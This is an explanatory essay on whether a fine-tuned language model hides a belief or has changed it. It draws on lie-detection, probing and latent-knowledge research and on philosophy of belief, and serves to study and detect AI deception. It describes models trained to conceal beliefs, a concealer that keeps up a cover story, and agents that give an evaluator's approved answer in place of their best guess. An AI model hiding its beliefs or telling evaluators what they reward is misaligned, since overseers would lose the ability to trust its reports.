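# Is there a fact about whether a fine-tuned language model hides a belief or has changed it?

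## The question, and an example to carry through

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further, in a stage called fine-tuning, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning on enough examples can also make a model assert a claim it used to deny. It is then unclear whether the model still holds its old view and conceals it, has changed its belief, or is in a mixed state that neither description fits. Researchers who build lie detectors for AI systems regularly run into this problem because they need models that they know are lying, rather than models that believe their own false statements.

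In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute consider a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other color. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned the answer as a conditioned reflex, "with no internal sense that it is asserting something false".

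The philosophy of mind offers a fourth possibility. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes people of whom it is not quite right to say either that they believe something or that they don't, and calls this in-between believing. He was writing about humans, and philosophers can dispute whether the category applies to neural networks, but a model partway through retraining is an obvious candidate.

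### What a model has in place of a list

Belief here has its plain philosophical sense, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can believe something without thinking about it, as most people usually do with the belief that they have heads.

If a machine stored its beliefs as sentences, checking them would be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an imaginary robot that keeps a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O in its memory, and retrieves it whenever the makeup of water matters. Engineers could check whether the robot had given up this belief by looking in its memory. Some philosophers think that human minds work roughly this way, and they speak of a sentence being in a person's "belief box", though they don't mean a literal box.

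A language model has no such file. It is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The models that Cooney, Africa and Irving tested have between two billion and a trillion weights. Training feeds the network text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. No engineer enters the statement that the sky is blue. Training produces weights that together make "blue" a likely continuation of "the color of a clear sky is", and many of the same weights also contribute to answers about oceans, eyes and French grammar. A printout of all the weights would have no line for the sky. Researchers disagree about whether they can still find something in the network that serves the same purpose as such a line.

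When the model runs, each layer of the network turns the incoming text into a new set of numbers, the activations. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while activations exist only as the model processes a particular text. The context window is the text a model can take in at one time. It holds the user's messages, the model's replies and any standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt). There are therefore two ways to make a model say "green". An instruction in the context window, such as "in this story the sky is green", changes the activations, and its effect lasts as long as the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and its effect lasts until someone changes them again.

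The question concerns assertion fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards a model for stating a given claim when asked about it. The trainer supplies questions about the sky with the answer "green", or scores the model's answers and favors the green ones, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model answers "green". The procedure doesn't refer to belief, so any change of weights that yields the right output will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accordingly say that standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs. They are right about what the procedure optimizes, but it may still change a belief, since that is one way to change the answers that depend on it.

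*Are language models rational?* (2024) ties belief much more closely to fine-tuning. It argues that a state counts as a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness, and that plain text prediction imposes no such standard. On this view, fine-tuning on human ratings can select internal states for their contribution to truthful answers, so a model may acquire beliefs only at that stage. If this is correct, the sky model is a strange case, because its last round of training selected for a falsehood.

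### Four tests and four states

The cheapest test is to ask the model what color the sky is. Unfortunately this is also exactly what the trainer changed.

An indirect task is one where the color of the sky matters but nobody asks about it. For example, we can ask the model whether a green kite or a blue one is harder to spot at noon on a clear day. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in their entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describe beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, so a person who believes that it is raining will treat this as true whenever rain is relevant to their reasoning. A model that believes the sky is green should therefore pick the green kite. Cooney and his coauthors used translation as an indirect task, because a model that takes its user to be a woman will choose feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French.

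A probe bypasses the model's answers. Researchers collect examples whose status they think they know, say a few thousand statements that the model treats as true and a few thousand that it treats as false. They run each one through the network, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. In the most common version the classifier is a weighted sum,

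score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations and the researchers fit the c's and b to the examples. A score above some threshold counts as "true". Then they run "the sky is green" through the network and see on which side it falls. Some probes target lying instead of truth. Cooney and colleagues built one by telling models to answer geography questions honestly, or to lie and then confess, or to lie and double down. They asked each time "did you lie in the last message?" and fitted the classifier to the activations at the yes-or-no reply. Either way the score measures a resemblance. It shows that the activations for this statement look like those for the examples that the researchers labeled true, or labeled lies, and it is only as good as the labels.

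Relearning tests look for traces of the old belief in the weights. The trainer takes the model that now answers "green", trains it back toward "blue", and counts the examples it needs. The count means little without a baseline, such as the number of examples the same model needs to learn the sky color of a made-up planet. If "blue" returns after far fewer examples than that, the weights probably never lost it. However, the retraining might teach the fact afresh. Cooney and colleagues raise a similar concern. They say that undoing a model's training in concealment is a practical way to show what it knows, but that the data must not put the belief back. One precaution is to retrain only on neighboring facts. If the fine-tuning also garbled the colors of grass and lemons, the trainer can restore those and check whether the model also returns to "blue" for the sky.

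With these tests in hand, it is possible to say what separates the four states.

Suppression, or concealment, means that the model keeps its old belief but has learned in training not to express it. Schwitzgebel gives a human example: Joe has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. His denial doesn't count against his believing that the beer is there, because he denies it only in a narrow range of circumstances. Once the guest goes home, Joe behaves like anybody else with beer in the fridge.

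In belief revision, the model loses its old belief and holds the trained claim. It should then treat the sky as green wherever the sky's color matters, including in cases the trainer never thought of.

In-between belief is a mixed state in which it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that the model believes the claim. Schwitzgebel's most useful example is the telephone number of his old apartment. At first he could recite it easily. Later he needed a prompt, and after that he expected only to recognize it in a list. He distinguishes such cases from low confidence. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a claim is unsure of it in every situation, whereas someone in between may be quite confident of it in one situation and quite confident of its opposite in another.

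A conditioned reflex is a learned link from question to answer, with no belief behind the answer. Smith and colleagues compare it to an opossum playing dead and to a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. They suggest testing whether the dog is trying to fool its owner by watching what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. Their machine learning example is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model very likely isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

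| State | Direct question | Indirect task | Probe reading of "the sky is green" | Relearning "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Green | Blue | False | Fast |
| Belief revision | Green, in any wording | Green | True | Slow, near the baseline |
| In-between belief | Green in some settings, blue in others | Mixed, often in a recognizable pattern | Weak, or different from one wording to the next | Fast for some kinds of question, slow for others |
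| Conditioned reflex | Green in wordings close to the training examples | Blue, as before the training | False as a statement, but no sign of lying as the model answers | Fast |

These are expectations, and some are less certain than a table makes them look. Suppression and reflex differ very little. The best ways to tell them apart are a probe that targets lying and follow-up questions. A model that is hiding something should answer those questions with a cover story, while a model with a reflex should struggle to answer them. A thorough concealer is even harder to detect, because it would recognize the kite question as a giveaway and pick the green kite. Its behavior would then match that of a model that had changed its mind. Smith and colleagues make the general point that interrogation is unreliable, by construction, on a model that is keeping up a lie.

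### Four ways to have no plain answer

People who say that "there is no telling" what the sky model believes may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the question is underdetermined, which is to say that there is a fact but the available evidence does not settle it. An example is the question of how many people crossed London Bridge on some Tuesday in 1750. Cooney and colleagues say that inferring belief from evidence may be underdetermined because different belief states can produce identical behavior. For the sky, this would mean that the model either is hiding "blue" or has given it up, but no test anyone can run shows which.

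A fact can also be a matter of degree. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a man 1.8 meters in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Further measurement won't help, because his height is already known exactly and the word "tall" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, the sky model might treat the sky as green in 70 of 100 varied tasks. That count would be a fact, but the model would neither clearly believe nor clearly not believe that the sky is green.

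The fact may also exist only relative to a context, as the time of day exists only relative to a place. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage by AI systems, treats belief this way. The sky model might believe "green" when answering a user in a chat and "blue" when completing an encyclopedia article. There would then be a fact about what it believes in each context, but not about what it believes in general. One of the paper's criteria credits a model with a belief when the model does well on training text that it could not do well on without internalizing the claim. Ordinary pretraining plausibly meets this condition for "blue". Assertion fine-tuning does not obviously meet it for "green", because the model could do just as well on that training text by learning to say "green" as a reflex.

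Finally, the question may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact for any amount of evidence to settle. The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's work on translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that a sentence always has alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world can decide between them. If the sky model were indeterminate in this way, one description would have it believing "blue" and wanting to say "green", another would have it believing "green" and keeping some old habits, and both would fit everything the model does, would do or contains. Smith and colleagues accept a mild form of this for belief in general. A man who says he left his keycard at home may have no exact belief about where at home it is, and there may be no deeper truth about whether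 he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This example leaves only a detail of his belief unsettled. For the sky model to be indeterminate in the sense that matters, there would have to be no fact about which of two contrary answers it believes, and the keycard example doesn't show that this is possible.

An observer who knew every weight, every activation and every answer the model would give in any circumstances might well be able to answer a question that is only underdetermined, but not one that is indeterminate, because an indeterminate question has no answer. Confusing the two leads to the bad argument that because we cannot find out, there is nothing to find out. Schwitzgebel explicitly disowns this argument.

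He also holds that "in between" can be a definite verdict. Once all of a person's relevant dispositions (tendencies to act, answer or infer in certain ways under certain conditions) are clear, "the case is closed". On this view, a researcher who had the complete pattern of the sky model's answers, and found it split, would have settled the question, just as "dusk" is a correct and complete answer to whether it is day or night. So a finding of in-between belief rules out a yes or a no, but it doesn't by itself support the claim that there is no fact.

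### A mixed set of results

The following results are an invention, and no laboratory has reported them. A model has been through assertion fine-tuning on the claim that the sky is green, and researchers have run all four tests on it:

- Asked the color of the sky, it answers "green".
- In indirect tasks it answers as if the sky were blue, and picks the blue kite as the harder one to spot.
- A probe for truth, fitted on unrelated statements, gives a reading that favors "green".
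- Retrained toward "blue", it gets there quickly, in a small fraction of the examples that it needs for the made-up planet.

None of the four states predicts this combination cleanly. Suppression and reflex each account for everything except the probe. Someone who favors either one has to explain the probe's reading some other way, perhaps by supposing that it picked up what the model is trained to say and not what the model takes to be true. Revision accounts for the direct answer and the probe, but not for the other two tests. In-between belief is compatible with all the results, but it would have been compatible with most other combinations too. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a very similar pattern in people who sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act quite contrary to it, and he classes it as in between. But his cases take the assertion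 to be sincere from the start, and nobody knows whether the sky model's assertion is sincere.

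## The view that the network's internal states settle the answer

A network's behavior comes from internal processes that researchers can inspect in full, so a definite verdict on the sky model looks possible. On the representational theory of belief, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes a claim when it has an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right causal role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this theory to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They expect it to give clearer answers than theories that start from behavior, because the behavioral evidence about models is limited but their internals are completely accessible. The internal state can be a pattern of activations across thousands of units rather than a stored sentence like the imaginary robot's, as long as the pattern has the right content and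 causal role.

Information in the network passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose that before the fine-tuning, when the sky model reads a question about the sky, a middle layer forms a state that represents the sky as blue. In suppression, this state still forms after the fine-tuning, but something in the later layers overrides it so that the model answers "green". In belief revision, the fine-tuning has changed the state itself, and the later layers pass on "green" just as they used to pass on "blue". Two such models might answer every question alike and still differ internally, whether or not anybody looked. A representationalist can also say that the thorough concealer, which picks the green kite to keep up its story, is a concealer because a state that represents the sky as blue helps cause that choice.

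The best evidence that networks contain states of this kind comes from a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein use as their main example. Li's team trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 percent. This result alone doesn't show that the network represents the board, because the activations might merely record the moves and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. Li's team therefore edited the activations so that they encoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match, and some of them were illegal on the real board. So it seems there is a fact about which color the network represents a square as being.

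The sky is a harder case because its color is relevant to an open-ended range of tasks, whereas the rules of Othello fix how a square's color affects the next move. Even the Othello result is less clear than it first seemed, since later researchers have suggested that the model picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

The phrase "the old state survives" also has two meanings. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations are in its weights, while its activations hold the representations at work at a given moment. A fine-tuned model might keep weights that let it relearn "blue" quickly, yet never form a "blue" state in any conversation, so a probe would find nothing. A representationalist has to decide whether such a model still believes that the sky is blue. The requirement that the state do a job counts against this belief,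 because a dormant trace does no job.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The conditions apply to a model's general way of marking statements as true or false. To tell whether a fine-tuned model believes the sky is green, researchers therefore have to establish that it still has such a way of marking statements, and then see how it marks "the sky is green".

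**Accuracy** means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models perform well, and true beliefs do that. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining and leave her views on monetary policy for later. The readings can still be accurate overall if one belief is false. If they stay right on other subjects, such as Paris and arithmetic, then a reading of "the sky is green" as true counts as revision, and a reading of it as false counts as suppression or a conditioned reflex. But fine-tuning could also make the readings wrong on many other questions. They would then no longer explain the model's successes, and the reading for the sky would not be evidence for either verdict.

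A probe's accuracy alone is a weak guide to what it tracks, because other properties go along with truth on any set of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being accepted by the scientific community and being easy to verify online. If a probe on the sky model tracks what most people accept, it will keep reading "blue" even if the model has changed its mind, and researchers will wrongly diagnose suppression. They will wrongly diagnose revision if the probe tracks what the model would answer, because it will then read "green" even if the model is hiding its belief.

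Levinstein and Herrmann had run into this problem in earlier experiments. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell published probes that were trained on statements labeled true or false and scored very well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing scores 50 percent on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements. Including some other negated sentences in the training didn't restore the probes' accuracy. The probes had found something that matched truth only in affirmative sentences.

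**Coherence** means that the readings respect logic and don't depend on wording. If they are degrees of belief, they should obey the laws of probability, so for any statement A,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the readings from the network's internal states are 0.9 for "the sky is green" and 0.8 for "the sky is not green". No degree of belief fits both numbers, because they should sum to 1. Training that rewards a particular wording could easily produce this pattern. If the readings remained coherent on other subjects, a representationalist should conclude that the model has beliefs but none about the color of the sky, and that its answer is a reflex. For the model to have changed its belief, related readings would have to change too, becoming low for "the sky is blue" and high for "the sky and the grass are the same color".

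Coherence is an attractive test for beliefs because it doesn't require labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, and a probe's readings should reflect that. Burns and colleagues built a probe on this idea in 2022. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it was also fragile and argued that coherence is too easy to satisfy. The claims most Westerners believe are roughly coherent, and so are the claims that are true in some imaginary world. A fine-tuned model might describe a world with a green sky without contradiction while believing that the real sky is blue.

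**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading works across subjects. If one direction in a network's activations marked truth for most subjects and the opposite direction marked it for one subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. Fine-tuning could produce such a reversal for statements about the sky alone. A probe fitted on unrelated statements would then indicate the opposite of what the network represents as true about the sky. This could explain the invented results, in which such a probe favored "green" although the model picked the blue kite. Until researchers check for a reversal by fitting a probe on statements closely related to the sky, the first probe's result can't show whether the model hides its belief or has changed it.

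**Use** means that the model relies on the representation to work out what to write, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by editing the state and checking whether the model's answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, the state was guiding the advice. For the sky model, they would push "the sky is blue" toward falsehood and repeat the kite question. If the model switches to the green kite, the old state survives and still affects its answers on that task. If no such edit changes any answer, the fine-tuning has rerouted the computation around the state. The network would still contain the information that the sky is blue, but this could not count as suppressing a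 belief, because the information would no longer function as one.

The most direct difference between a belief and a leftover representation is that the model uses the belief, but use is also the hardest condition to test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the effect of editing a grammatical feature is predictable. After "People", changing the feature from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict, because beliefs affect behavior only in combination with other things, such as the model's aims. A truthful model and a deceitful one both do better with true beliefs, but they use them very differently.

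All four conditions describe a model at one time, but the question about the sky concerns a change. In the standard Bayesian account, a person who learns E moves from old probabilities P₀ to new ones by the rule P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). Herrmann and Levinstein mention this rule but decline to impose any such condition on a model whose weights are changing. So on their account, "revision" can only mean that the readings before and after fine-tuning differ. A probe fitted to the old weights may misread the new ones, so researchers have to fit and check a probe separately on each model before comparing the readings.

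### When no single representation covers every context

There is some evidence that uniformity fails in real models. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of different types of statement without a unified truth feature. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, detectors based on activations or output probabilities got much worse on models trained to hide a belief. These failures may reflect poor probes rather than the absence of a common representation.

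If uniformity fails, what a representationalist should say about the sky depends on how it fails. In the mildest case, the network encodes truth differently for different subjects, but it still represents "the sky is blue" as true and uses that representation in its reasoning wherever the sky is relevant. This makes measurement harder, because researchers need several probes instead of one, but the question about the sky still has an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to us, and they expect better tools to change how it can be satisfied.

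At the opposite extreme, the network might have no state that functions as a belief about the sky's color on any task. It might produce each answer by a separate narrow rule. The representational view still gives a definite answer in this case. The model has no belief about the sky's color, so it neither conceals a belief that the sky is blue nor has come to believe that it is green.

The difficult case lies between them. Suppose that a state representing the sky as green guides the model's replies to users, and a separate state representing it as blue guides its work on encyclopedia articles. One could say that the model has two contradictory beliefs, or that it has none because neither state guides it everywhere. The four conditions don't settle this, since they come in degrees and nobody has fixed how fully a state must meet them. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model with a piecemeal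 way of tracking truth would have beliefs in "some" sense, without a single belief-like representation. They add that if nothing in a model met their conditions, it would be less helpful to attribute beliefs to it. These are judgments about when it is useful to attribute beliefs, so a strict yes or no requires a stronger theory.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires may be that their answers shift from one conversation to the next. They consider two responses. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that no single agent contradicts itself. Or one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might tell different people different things, in which case some of its answers are lies. The choice between these responses decides whether the sky model is suppressing anything, because if the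 "green" conversation is a separate agent, that agent is sincere.

In this middle case, a full account of the network would list every state, its content and the tasks it guides. Each item on the list would be a matter of fact, but we would still need a rule for turning the list into a single statement of what the model believes. So on the representational view there is a fact about the internal states in every case, but those states settle whether the belief was suppressed or revised only when one of them guides most of the tasks.

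### What claims about a model's confidence mean

Researchers often say that a model is 75 percent confident of something. If they meant this only figuratively, there would be nothing to dispute about what the sky model "really" believes. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists generally mean such claims about credences (degrees of confidence in a proposition) literally, as descriptions of the model that can be true or false.

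They begin by noting that the claims look like descriptions and that scientists back them with measurements. They then reject two ways of explaining the claims away. Scientists can't simply mean the probability that the model gives to the next word, because they attribute confidence about many subjects, including who directed *Fight Club*. They also can't simply mean a number that engineers have tuned to be useful, because many of them say they aim to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated speaker.

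This is a claim about what scientists mean, and it supports the representational view less than it might appear to. A whole class of literal statements can be false, as statements about the personalities of ghosts are if there are no ghosts, and literal statements can have borderline cases, as "he is tall" does. Keeling and Street treat the existence of credences in language models as a separate question, and they find it plausible but unproven. Credences might be the best explanation of how a model can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe it, but the model might instead be registering statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict truth better than chance show that activations contain information about truth, but they would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

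Their third question is whether anybody could find out what a model's credences are, supposing that it has some. They doubt that the usual methods work. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but models choose their words partly by chance, so any reply is one of several that it could have given. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called the temperature, T, which the user chooses. A network gives each possible next word k a raw score x_k and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

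p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σᵢ e^(x_i / T).

If "green" scores 2 and "blue" scores 1, and there are no other candidates, the model answers "green" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. The weights are the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street think a reasonable remedy is to use the temperature from training (typically 1) and sample from the full range of words. But they still see no established mechanism by which a model's confidence would show up in how often it gives each answer.

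The last method reads a model's credence directly from its output probabilities, but these are probabilities of words, and a credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. Suppose we ask whether the sky is green and the model gives 50 percent to "Yes", 10 percent to "Sure", 20 percent to "No" and 15 percent to "Probably", with the rest going to irrelevant words. If we count only the words that affirm or deny the claim, its credence would be 60/80, or 75 percent. But "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim too, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine its 15 percent with the 60 percent for "Yes" and "Sure". The probabilities also change when the question is reworded.

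After assertion fine-tuning, a model that successfully conceals its belief would be expected to show a high credence in "green" on any of these output-based measures too. So even if the sky model has a definite degree of confidence in "green", we can't use these methods to tell whether it is high or low.

### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to train the model to report its beliefs honestly, so that nobody has to read them off its activations. Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Latent facts are those the questioners can't observe themselves. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

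They represent the world by a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable given its causes. The AI system, or agent, has its own model of the same variables, which may be mistaken. An answer y about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the agent's best guess, meaning that for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

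where Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model and o is what it observes. Their example is a soccer referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen wrongly report a player offside and he repeats the call, he is honest but not truthful.

The results assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that the developers can reward answers based only on what they can observe themselves. The main theorem also assumes that training could produce any "robustly capable" agent, meaning any agent that gives the best-rewarded answers across all the training conditions.

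Friedl and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the honest answers and the truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, which is a reason to reward true answers. In practice, though, training rewards the answers that an evaluator judges to be true. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict during training, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. Training may still produce one if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions.

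The impossibility theorem has a short proof. An agent could have the goal of giving the answer that is most probably true, or the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator would approve. As long as the evaluator is always right, both goals lead to the same answers and earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Outside the training conditions, the evaluator makes a mistake somewhere, and an agent with the second goal makes it too. For instance, an agent trained to judge computer code might learn to spot errors or to predict which errors a human engineer would spot. These two policies differ only on code whose errors are too subtle for the engineer. The theorem shows that rewards for behavior can't rule out a bad outcome, but it doesn't give the probability of one.

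The result about learnable mistakes does not prove that the sky model is hiding a belief, even though a trainer who rewards "green" is an evaluator making a very predictable mistake. The result covers agents that give the best-rewarded answer under every shift in their environment, and that need an accurate model of the world to do so. If "green" always gets the highest reward, a model can answer the sky question perfectly by the trainer's standard without keeping track of the sky. For such a model, the result gives no reason to think that its internal states still represent the sky as blue.

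The theorem concerns whether developers can reach a belief by training, and it assumes there is a belief to reach. Friedl and colleagues write the agent's model of the world into their definitions, so the agent always has a best guess (or a tie) about every variable. They show that behavior during training leaves the agent's honesty underdetermined, in the previous section's sense. Their result is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the question is indeterminate. It also covers only training that does not favor one capable agent over another. They suggest research on using a network's internals as a source of feedback, and a representationalist would also look to the internals for an answer.

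They come closer to asking whether such a fact exists when they list the limits of their work. They assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would mean if a question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. This is probably not a problem for the color of the sky, because language models learn about color from an enormous amount of human writing. It is more serious for a claim that only the fine-tuning introduced, because the model may never have had a representation of the subject for the training to change or override.

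## The view that belief is a pattern of dispositions and can be in between

Even a complete list of a network's internal states and the tasks they guide would leave open what the model believes. Dispositionalists start from the tasks. They hold that believing something is having a certain pattern of tendencies to act, infer and feel, whatever produces that pattern. The idea goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example in 1949 was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. People who believe this will say so, object to denials and draw consequences from it. They will also skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn other skaters.

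Schwitzgebel built his account of in-between belief on Ryle's idea. He describes a disposition with a conditional of the form "if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to." Salt is soluble even while it sits in a jar, because it will dissolve if someone puts it in water. Similarly, a skater can believe while asleep that the ice is thin. A stereotype is the cluster of properties that people associate with a thing, as they associate stripes with tigers. The stereotype for a personality trait such as being hot-tempered consists of dispositions, for example to get angry at minor provocations and to cool off slowly. Schwitzgebel thinks that beliefs also have stereotypes made up of dispositions.

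The stereotype for a belief, such as the belief that the ice is thin, contains three kinds of disposition. Behavioral dispositions are tendencies to speak and act, such as warning other skaters. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as concluding that a heavy sled would fall through. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise when the ice turns out to be a foot thick. To believe a claim is to match its stereotype well enough and in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silent agreement isn't sufficient, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

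Someone who matches only part of the stereotype for a belief is in between having it and lacking it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when they write excellent essays. It is fair to say that she believes the races are equally intelligent if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and fair to say that she doesn't if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. To describe her carefully in general, we would say neither and instead set out how she judges, reacts and grades.

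### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel calls his position superficialism in a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. A superficialist about some property thinks that whether a thing has it depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe. For belief, Schwitzgebel counts behavior, conscious experience and the cognitive states definable in terms of these as the surface, but not neural states or low-level architecture. On this view, an alien with completely different internal workings would find plaid dungarees hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of people who wore them.

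If a language model has no conscious experiences, it lacks all the phenomenal dispositions, and Schwitzgebel says that it could then be an in-between believer at best. That would be true of the sky model both before and after its fine-tuning, and of its views on Paris as well as the sky. Calling the model an in-between believer would therefore not show what the fine-tuning did.

Schwitzgebel avoids the problem by defining a thinner notion, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk and which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a starred belief that P if it meets five rough conditions:

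- It consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly.
- It frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, claims ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P.
- It commonly draws conclusions from P and its other starred beliefs when those conclusions matter to its output, or enters a state that makes it easier to output them later.
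- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

He judged that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions, though he expected that to change quickly. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the sequence and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The color of the sky is also common knowledge, so the sky model very probably had a starred belief in "blue" before anyone retrained it.

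### The sky model's profile

The earlier invented results included only one direct question and one kind of indirect task, which is too little for a dispositional profile. Suppose researchers test the model further and find the following, also invented.

| Disposition | What the model does | Which belief it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "What color is the sky?" | Says "green" | Green |
| Answering the same question in new wordings and in French | Says "green" | Green |
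| Responding to a user who says that the sky is blue | Disagrees | Green |
| Picking the kite that is harder to spot at noon | Picks the blue one | Blue |
| Ordering paint for a stage backdrop of a clear day | Orders light blue | Blue |
| Judging whether the sky and the grass are the same color | Says they are different | Blue |
| Explaining what gives the sky its color | Says that air scatters blue light more than red | Blue |
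| Reconsidering when a user supplies measurements of skylight | Repeats "green" | Neither, since a sincere believer should at least hesitate |
| Feeling surprise at a photograph of a green sky | Unknown, and perhaps impossible | Neither |

"Green" meets the first of the five conditions. It fails the second and fourth because the model doesn't use it in other tasks, and the third because the model denies that the sky matches the grass. The model does use "blue" in the indirect tasks, but "blue" fails the first and third conditions because the model consistently denies it. So the model has neither starred belief, and it is in between unless something excuses one side of the pattern.

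Excuses matter because dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe, who denies having beer because he is too stingy to share it, still counts as believing that he has some, because his intention to lie excuses the denial. Schwitzgebel offers no strict rule for what counts as an excuse, but he considers how wide the range of circumstances is in which the subject departs from the stereotype, and how much those circumstances matter. Researchers could look for a reason the sky model might have to say "green" and then remove it. They might tell the model that its trainers no longer want that answer, or that a pilot's safety depends on an accurate one. If it switches to "blue", its denial looks like Joe's, and suppression is the better description. If it still says "green" even without that reason, there is less reason to treat the answer as a lie.

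The table omits probe readings because, for a superficialist, activations are not part of the belief. They help cause the pattern of dispositions, and reading them may help researchers predict it. The table also omits fast relearning, since someone who would quickly relearn an old telephone number does not already believe that it ends in 7.

### What "in between" settles

Schwitzgebel shows how readers who insist that every statement is either true or false can treat "in between" as a third answer alongside yes and no. They can say it is false that Juliet believes the races are equal and false that she believes they are unequal, but true that she in-between believes each. Some vagueness remains, because there will be cases on the border between believing and in-between believing.

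When a belief is in between, Schwitzgebel recommends neither ascribing nor denying it. That could be a refusal to answer, but he also shows what we can say about such cases by comparing Juliet to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. A friend who wants to borrow it to print a dissertation should hear that it is unstable, and a child who wants to play games on it can hear that it is stable. Anyone who wants a full answer needs to know about the print jobs.

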